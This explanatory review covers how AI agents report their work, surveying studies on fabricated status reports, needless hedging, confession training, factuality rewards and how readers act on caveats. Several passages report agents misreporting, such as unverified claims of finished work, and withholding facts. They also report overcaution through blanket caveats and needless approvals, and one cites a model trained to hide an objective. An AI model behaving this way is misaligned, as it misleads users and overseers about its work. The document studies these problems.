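### Telling an agent to check its claims

Instructions are the easiest intervention, and model developers recommend several. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the agent to check each claim against a tool result before it reports progress, and to say so if something is not yet verified. To prevent blanket hedging, it also suggests telling the agent that when work is done and verified, it should "state it plainly without hedging".

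Anthropic says this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its testing, even on tasks designed to produce them. The guide gives no rates, doesn't describe the tasks, and doesn't say whether the agent hedged more or less. The instruction seems sensible, but Anthropic's claim isn't backed by published measurements.

GPT models added more caveats when asked to check their claims, and more still when asked to address reviewers' concerns, in experiments by Liao and colleagues (2026) cited in Chang (2026), *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*. Many of these caveats gave a careful reader no new information. Anthropic's final clause may counteract this effect, but a fair test would have to count needless caveats with and without the clause.

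Chang's study is one of the few to count both overclaiming and needless hedging. A model expanded 25 short drafts about business projects into reports of roughly 500 words. A different model then counted the needless caveats and the facts that the draft did not support, and checked how many of the draft's claims survived. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The expanded report added a caveat that delivering the technology alone would not prove that the project had met its objectives, which the draft had not suggested.

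| Instructions to the writer | Needless caveats | Unsupported facts | Draft's claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the draft | 59 | 2 | 80.4% |
| Also "avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78.2% |
| Chang's three-agent system | 2 | 0 | 93.1% |

Simply banning defensive writing removed most of the caveats, but unsupported facts rose from 2 to 51. Counting only caveats would have made the ban look like a success. Chang doesn't explain the rise, but a model with 500 words to fill may have replaced the caveats with invented details.

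The three-agent system separates criticism from writing. A reviewer lists possible objections to the draft, and a filter estimates how likely an ordinary reader is to raise each one. The writer starts with a fresh context and receives only the likely objections. Chang tells it not to go beyond the evidence when replying to them, and not to weaken any claim they don't address.

The separation seems to matter because a model has trouble ignoring an objection in its input. When Chang gave the writer every objection with its estimated probability and told it to ignore the unlikely ones, an objection rated at 10% still ended up in the report. The objections also affected claims they didn't address. When each objection combined several points, the writer kept only about 40% of the draft's unrelated claims. Splitting the objections into single points raised this to 70%, and an instruction not to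 weaken other claims raised it to 88%.

But a one-sentence instruction to the writer worked about as well as the whole three-agent system. When Chang told the writer that it need not consider doubts or claims absent from the draft, the writer added one needless caveat and kept 487 of the draft's 509 claims (95.7%). Chang says this instruction did not make the writer overstate the draft. The three-agent system is therefore worth its extra cost mainly when a report should answer some of its readers' likely objections.

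These were short business drafts, and no human checked the counts. An agent's transcript is much longer and messier. Even so, the results suggest that one way to use Anthropic's advice could be to have one agent audit the claims and another write the report from the findings, without seeing every doubt that came up. Anthropic's guide says that separate checkers with a fresh context tend to outperform self-criticism, but again gives no figures.

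Vendors' other advice on reports is mostly about making them readable. The Fable 5 guide recommends opening with the outcome and leaving out details that would not change what the reader does next. The login agent would still report the broken lock if it followed this advice, but it might omit the lock if a developer asked only for brevity.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns about caution building up in agents' actions, for developers whose agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Its separate entry on final reports is about making them easy to follow. The guide also advises developers to review instructions written for earlier models, but that advice covers everything in an old system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives), not just hedging. Caution might build up in reports too if a team responded to every overclaim by adding a rule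 about caveats, but that is a guess.

Removing old instructions may also make reports less accurate. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic says it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Coding evaluations such as SWE-bench commonly don't score the agent's closing message, so a change in the accuracy of reports could easily go unnoticed.

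### A separate confession

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession about it. The model's reward for an honest confession is separate from its reward for the task, so admitting a fault should not reduce its task reward.

This improves the incentives described earlier. A login agent rewarded for looking finished could still submit report A, but it would then gain by confessing that it never tested three of the items and that the lock had failed. Report A would be as misleading as before, so a user would benefit only if the confession reached them or a monitoring system read it and acted on it.

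According to the same summary, the method achieved a low rate of false negatives, meaning that the model seldom misbehaved without confessing. To judge whether the confessions are informative, a reader also needs to know how often the model confessed when it had done nothing wrong, because a model that always confessed would have no false negatives.

Models sometimes confess to things they were not trained to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about four traits they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 31 of 160 answers (19%), while two Qwen models confessed in one and four. Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary models occasionally invent citations, but it confessed just as often to a trait concerning animal welfare. The figures show that false confession is a real risk and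 varies by model, but they don't measure how often OpenAI's method causes it, because none of these models had OpenAI's training.

The method should also be compared with directly asking a model that has had no special training. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted at once that they had not finished when asked directly. If a direct question works that well, the case for training requires evidence that it produces admissions the question would miss, without adding false ones.

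*Spilling the Beans* trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The effect carried over to a much harder setting, in which the model was told to pursue a hidden objective without being caught. It became more likely to reveal that objective when questioned. *Split Personality Training* trains an honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does that task, whereas the other two methods adjust the weights that the model uses for everything. The paper notes that adjusting those shared weights could in theory make the model worse at its work.

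### Rewarding detail as well as accuracy

The best measurements of the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness come from training models on long factual answers. Like a work report, a long answer contains many claims, and the model can avoid errors by making fewer of them.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with three parts. A program splits each answer into claims and uses web searches to check them. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

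F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W.

The first part is close to precision. The second rewards detail, and λ here is the weight on detail, not the penalty for an error. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and its W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one answer makes ten claims, all correct, and another makes 40, of which 30 are correct. The first part of the score is 0.91 for the shorter answer and 0.73 for the longer one. With a detail weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.15 and 1.08, so the shorter answer still scores higher. The longer answer would score higher only if the weight exceeded about 0.17.

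However, this reward gives the model reason to leave out its weaker claims but not to withhold everything, whereas subtracting points for each error can make withholding everything worthwhile. An answer with no claims scores 0 on the first part of the reward, and an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5. Adding another claim raises that score on average whenever the claim's chance of being right is above the current score.

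Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
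| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (detail weight 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (detail weight 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for accuracy learns to write shorter, less detailed answers. Their published averages support this for imitation: a model trained on the most precise of ten sample answers gave a quarter fewer correct claims. Reinforcement learning on precision alone instead raised the average number of correct claims from 23.5 to 30.0, but it made the answers less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

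Adding a reward for detail without one for relevance made this worse. The model made more correct claims, with higher precision, but the judge preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Padding a work report with irrelevant detail has the same effect.

With the relevance reward in place, a small detail reward worked as intended, raising correct claims from 29.0 to 32.8 per answer while precision fell by one point and the preference rate by 2.6. The larger detail reward raised correct claims to 44.2, but it also raised unsupported ones from 10.8 to 17.0, and the judge preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues chose the version with no detail reward as their main model. They caution that a model may learn the quirks of the program that scores it, and no human checked the results.

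*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of a model withholding what it knows. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with different mixtures of two rewards. One was the average truthfulness of an answer's claims, as estimated by a trained scorer, and the other used a checklist of facts the answer should contain. The results below are for LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers. Recall measures how much correct information an answer includes.

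| Rewards | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Half truthfulness, half checklist | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The truthfulness reward alone greatly improved precision but cut recall almost in half. The mixture improved both, though its gain in precision was less than half as large. On two other sets of questions, the truthfulness reward alone raised recall slightly, but a judge preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's only 37% and 15% of the time, compared with 95% and 66% for the mixture.

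The scoring formulas may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues averaged truthfulness over the claims, so one safe claim could score as high as 50 claims, and they also deducted points for excessive length. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, one safe claim scores about half as high as 50 claims.

Their checklist is the part most worth adapting for work reports. To build it, they asked the untrained model each question eight times, split its answers into claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. The trained model then lost marks for leaving out facts it had shown it could state. Padding an answer with extra facts did not raise the checklist score.

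Some items on the fixed list for scoring a work report could come from the transcript in the same way, namely the results the agent established and the failures it saw. The rest, such as the untested phone app, would still have to come from the user's request.

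## How strongly should each claim be hedged, and do readers understand the hedge?

A caveat is worth including if it could change what the reader does next. Many of models' hedges don't meet this standard, because most wrong answers carry no hedge and many hedged answers are right. Readers respond to hedged wording, but they disagree about what words such as "likely" mean, and general warnings seem to have little effect.

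### When a caveat is worth including

OpenAI (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A model should voice uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", depending on how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In one example, a user asks for a poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in every line. A model that is very unsure of its count should add that the user may want to double-check it. In another, a model correctly recalls a string of characters that is widespread on the web but adds "If I remember correctly", which OpenAI counts as a minor fault. Unlike the syllable caveat, this one weakens a correct answer without giving the user anything useful to do.

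The login example can make the rule more exact. The following figures are invented, and the derivation does not come from a published study.

Suppose testing login in the phone app takes 20 minutes, and login has a 40% chance of failing. If the fault reaches users, emergency repairs and support will take 600 minutes. A reader who gets no warning and releases the repair untested loses 0.4 × 600 = 240 minutes on average. A reader who sees the warning can spend 20 minutes on the test and avoid that loss, so the warning belongs in the report.

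Now suppose the evidence about the phone app is the same, but the work is an early draft and the team will test the app before release regardless of the report. Finding the fault later instead of now would add only 15 minutes of rework. The expected loss is 0.4 × 15 = 6 minutes, less than the 20 minutes a separate test would take. A sensible reader would carry on with or without the warning, so it adds only reading time.

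In general, a warning can help when

chance of failure × damage > cost of rechecking.

Before release, the break-even chance of failure is 20 ÷ 600, or about 3%. If logging out passed its test and has only a 1% chance of a hidden fault, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so a remark that the agent tried only one browser would not be worth including.

The rule covers warnings, not statements about what was tested. Even in the draft, the agent must not call the phone app verified. It should keep the label "not tested", which takes almost no time to read, because drafts turn into releases and an agent that resumes the work later may have no other record of what was tested. Both reports should mention the broken lock, since the reader can start fixing it without running another test.

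The right strength for a hedge also depends on the stakes. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't assign them values, but suppose they are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3 points. A model would then score best by answering plainly when it is more than 83% likely to be right, hedging between 63% and 83%, and not answering below that. If a confident wrong answer were worth −9 points, the model should hedge between 63% and 95%.

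The wording quoted here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that removed some guidance for older models and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### How much models' hedges reveal

Hedges can help a reader decide what to check only if they appear more often on wrong claims than on right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Two raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

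About one answer in six contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was a real but weak sign of error. A reader who rechecked only the hedged answers would have missed the 75.3% of wrong answers that had no hedge.

Hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is low mainly because in about 70% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the two tie, meaning that either both contain a hedge or neither does.

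Under the rule for caveats, these hedges would help little. At those error rates, a hedged answer is worth rechecking when the damage from an error is more than about 1.6 times the effort of a check, and an unhedged answer when it is more than about 2.5 times. The hedge changes the best decision only when the damage falls between those two thresholds. If the damage is lower, the reader should check neither kind of answer, and if it is higher, the reader should check both.

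Missing information barely changed how the models worded their answers. Without the key detail, they asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be chance. The models stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in just 27 of 471 such answers. An agent would do the equivalent in a work report if it tested one of two login pages without saying which.

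The 75.3% figure depends on a strict definition of a hedge. The raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers did contain mild caution. The raters also agreed only moderately at first, then reread the definitions and scored the wording again. The models answered from memory with little or no reasoning, whereas an agent writing a work report can consult its transcript. The results are therefore a reason to be wary of spontaneous hedges, but they don't measure how well agents hedge their reports.

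### Matching the wording to the confidence

Asking a model to express uncertainty makes its wording match its confidence somewhat better. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models without such an instruction sounded almost fully certain even when they were very unsure. An instruction improved the match by up to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means wording and confidence are unrelated. The exact phrasing of the instruction mattered little.

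Training can bring a model's hedges closer to its actual confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called faithful uncertainty tuning. The model answers each training question ten times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of its other answers that do not contradict it. A second model then adds a matching phrase to the answer, such as "likely" for 55–70% or "very likely" for 80–90%. The first model trains on these hedged answers, and nobody has to supply the correct ones.

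For a model with 13 billion parameters, the score on the same scale rose from 0.52 to 0.78. When the researchers only asked the model to express uncertainty, the score was 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by between about half a point and 3.6 points.

These hedges match how consistently the model gives an answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain. An agent could likewise repeat in ten drafts that it had tested the phone app when it hadn't, so the confidence stated in work reports would have to be based on the transcript.

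Some of the hedged answers would also be of little use to a reader. On the hardest set of questions, the trained model described 54% of its own answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed Two of Us, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". The wording accurately reflects the model's doubt, but "I don't know" would be clearer.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. Their most reliable version works in four steps:

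1. The model answers the question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning gives a first estimate of confidence.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers corrects that estimate if the model tends to be overconfident or underconfident.
3. A program searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that convey the closest level of confidence.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

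On reading-comprehension questions, this method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 59%. A measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right fell by 66%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the reductions were 50% and 22%. The method did better than asking the model to hedge and than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without any phrases.

The "readers" in these tests were three small language models. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but the same models rated both the list of phrases and the finished answers. That gives the method an advantage it might not have with people.

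The search for phrases may be necessary because models are poor at choosing words for a probability, even when they are given it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants, and had them choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they did not reliably pick phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities. Giving them the exact likelihood did not fix this. GPT-5.4 was among the nine, but most of the others were small. If an agent has a trustworthy probability for a claim, it seems safer to let a program choose the words.

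### What readers do with confident and hedged answers

*U-Lens* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which uncertainty expressed in words changed users' trust, their agreement with a model, their decisions and their performance. It is harder to tell whether such wording leads users to check the right answers.

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident wording.

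| Language | Participants relied on confident wording | GPT-4o was wrong when confident | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues treat the product of the two percentages as the risk that a person will rely on a confident wrong answer. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different questions. It is also debatable whether 66% is too much reliance on wording that was right 89% of the time. That depends on how long it takes to look up an answer and how serious an error would be, and the experiment specified neither.

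GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. Yet the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Readers seem to treat hedges as less of a warning where they are a normal part of polite speech. An agent that hedges every claim might teach its readers to take its hedges less seriously too, though a difference between languages can't prove that.

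People also tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, according to earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues. A reader is therefore likely to take "Login works in the phone app" as a strong assurance, even if the agent never wrote "verified" or "definitely".

More detailed displays of uncertainty can lead people to check less for themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which participants made decisions with help from a model whose uncertainty was shown at one of three levels of detail. When it was shown on individual words or word fragments, people agreed with the model more often. When it was shown on the relations between things in the answer, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently relying on the display instead. Labels on each claim in a work report could also lead readers to check less, which would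 save time if the labels were accurate but let errors go unnoticed if they weren't.

Visible signs of trouble can be more useful than a vague hedge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Similarly, an agent can report that a test passed once and failed once instead of calling the result "fairly reliable".

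### What "likely" means to different people

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers containing hedges and give the lowest and highest confidence the model seemed to have in each. A single reader's range averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Some readers of the same sentence gave ranges that did not overlap.

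Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. Yet in the previous experiment, people relied on confident answers most often in Japanese. The two studies used different people and phrases, but together they suggest that knowing how readers interpret a word is not enough to predict whether they will act on it. Terranova and colleagues kept only seven to ten readers per language, so the differences between particular languages are less certain than the overall spread.

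The ambiguity matters only if it changes a decision. Eikema and colleagues used "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. In the login example, the reader should test the phone app before release unless it is at least 97% likely to work, so they should run the test whichever phrase the agent uses. But a reader who would accept a 60% chance might read "likely" as 55% and run the test, or as 70% and skip it. In that case, the agent should explain the evidence or give a figure.

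### Warnings on every answer

If each test takes 20 minutes, the reader of report C, which marks all ten items "unverified", would need 200 minutes to recheck them before release, compared with 60 for the reader of report B. Report C's labels don't help the reader choose which items to recheck, so a reader who ignores them is not necessarily careless or tired of warnings.

Direct tests of standard disclaimers are discouraging. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such warnings in clinical decision-making, and its title states the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advisers, cites the same trial. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), the review found that warning labels may be a weak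 safeguard. It also describes an experiment with 77 people in which those who relied too heavily on a model sometimes hesitated over false information and then accepted it anyway. Making readers doubt a claim may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

There is only thin evidence for some researchers' view that fatigue explains the weak effect of disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice, some with a standard disclaimer in small type, bold type or a banner at the top. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The average ratings were between 3.23 and 3.40 with a disclaimer and 3.12 without one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are probably a poor measure of real behaviour.

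Todkar interprets some of the results as "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking a familiar notice. But each participant saw only about ten paragraphs, and the study did not measure whether disclaimers lost their effect over time. One participant said a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same readers over many reports and record how often they checked the items that carried a warning, which none of these studies did.

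Models already attach caveats to nearly every answer on some subjects. Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions related to safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. The answers contained a safety caveat 91% of the time when the user gave no identity and 94% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician. The raters recorded only whether a caveat was present, so these rates include necessary ones, such as a warning about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia when the user has asked why not to mix them.

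### Words, percentages and status labels

An agent can describe the untested phone app in several ways, and each gives the reader different information.

| Wording | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The phone app should work" | The agent expects it to work | Readers disagree about how confident "should" sounds |
| "The phone app is 60% likely to work" | A figure to weigh against the cost of a test | The figure may be badly wrong |
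| "Phone app: not tested" | The evidence status | Nothing about how likely or serious a fault is |
| "Phone app not tested; try logging in there before release" | The evidence status and the next step | Longer, and unnecessary in an early draft |

Percentages are the most precise hedges, but models can't always produce good ones. In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than their worded hedges. Confidence taken directly from the models' internal probabilities was better calibrated than either. Eikema and colleagues trained a numerical version of their method that matched the model's confidence slightly better than words did, at 0.81 against 0.78. The two results are compatible because the trained version calculated its figure from the model's internal state, whereas Terranova and colleagues asked the models to write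 one down. Readers therefore have reason to trust a percentage only if someone has tested how the agent produces it.

OpenAI's default is for its models to express uncertainty in everyday language and give percentages only on request. That is reasonable in conversation, but an agent reporting on its work usually has better evidence than its own confidence, because the transcript shows whether it ran the test. The agent can report that fact with a status label, so that readers don't have to interpret "probably" and the agent doesn't have to estimate a probability.

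The best default is probably to put a short status label on every claim that matters and add a sentence only where the reader should do something. No experiment in this literature has compared this approach with hedging words and percentages by measuring which faults readers of work reports then find.

### When a missed error is very costly

The best argument for a routine disclaimer is that an agent can't warn about errors it doesn't know it has made. If three-quarters of wrong answers carry no hedge, as in the tests by Sadi and colleagues, a reader who checks only the hedged answers will miss most of the errors. A general warning at least applies to the unhedged answers too.

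In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, James O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI. Pataranutaporn thinks that removing disclaimers will make people worry less about false medical advice and use the products more. This is an expert's opinion, and the trial by Kıyak and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that restoring the warnings would do much.

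The rule for caveats supports checking everything when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the login system protects patients' records, and a fault would lead to 10,000 minutes of work. If even a claim that passed its test has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, its expected loss is 100 minutes. A second test would take only 20 minutes, so all ten claims are worth rechecking.

Ten separate caveats would still be a poor way to get the tests repeated. The agent could give one instruction, such as "A second person should repeat all ten tests before release", and keep the labels that show which tests passed, which failed and which it never ran. Making the release system require the repeat tests would be safer still, because it wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a warning. A legal or professional duty may also require a disclaimer, whatever its effect on readers, but the disclaimer should not replace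 the check.

### Agents as readers

Agents increasingly read each other's reports, but there is little evidence on how they treat hedges. No published experiment appears to have varied the caveats in one agent's report and then measured how a second agent used the report.

Models can recognise hedged wording, but they don't always act sensibly on it. Eikema and colleagues rated how certain 100 answers sounded and compared their ratings with GPT-5's. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92. However, Chang's writing model used an objection marked as only 10% likely, and Jeffries's agents passed on only part of a caution about page numbers.

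General warnings may work better on models than on people. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test in which researchers slipped false medical details into their questions. The chatbots often repeated and elaborated on them. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate greatly reduced this. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports that the rate for GPT-4o fell from around 50% to less than 25%.

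That caution combined doubt with instructions to the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty, so it is closer to an instruction to check than to a typical disclaimer. When another agent will read a report, it therefore seems wise to write the next step as an instruction ("run the phone-app login test before release") rather than leave the agent to infer it from "should work". The published accounts give no figures on whether the warned models also began to reject true details, which would be the equivalent of blanket hedging.
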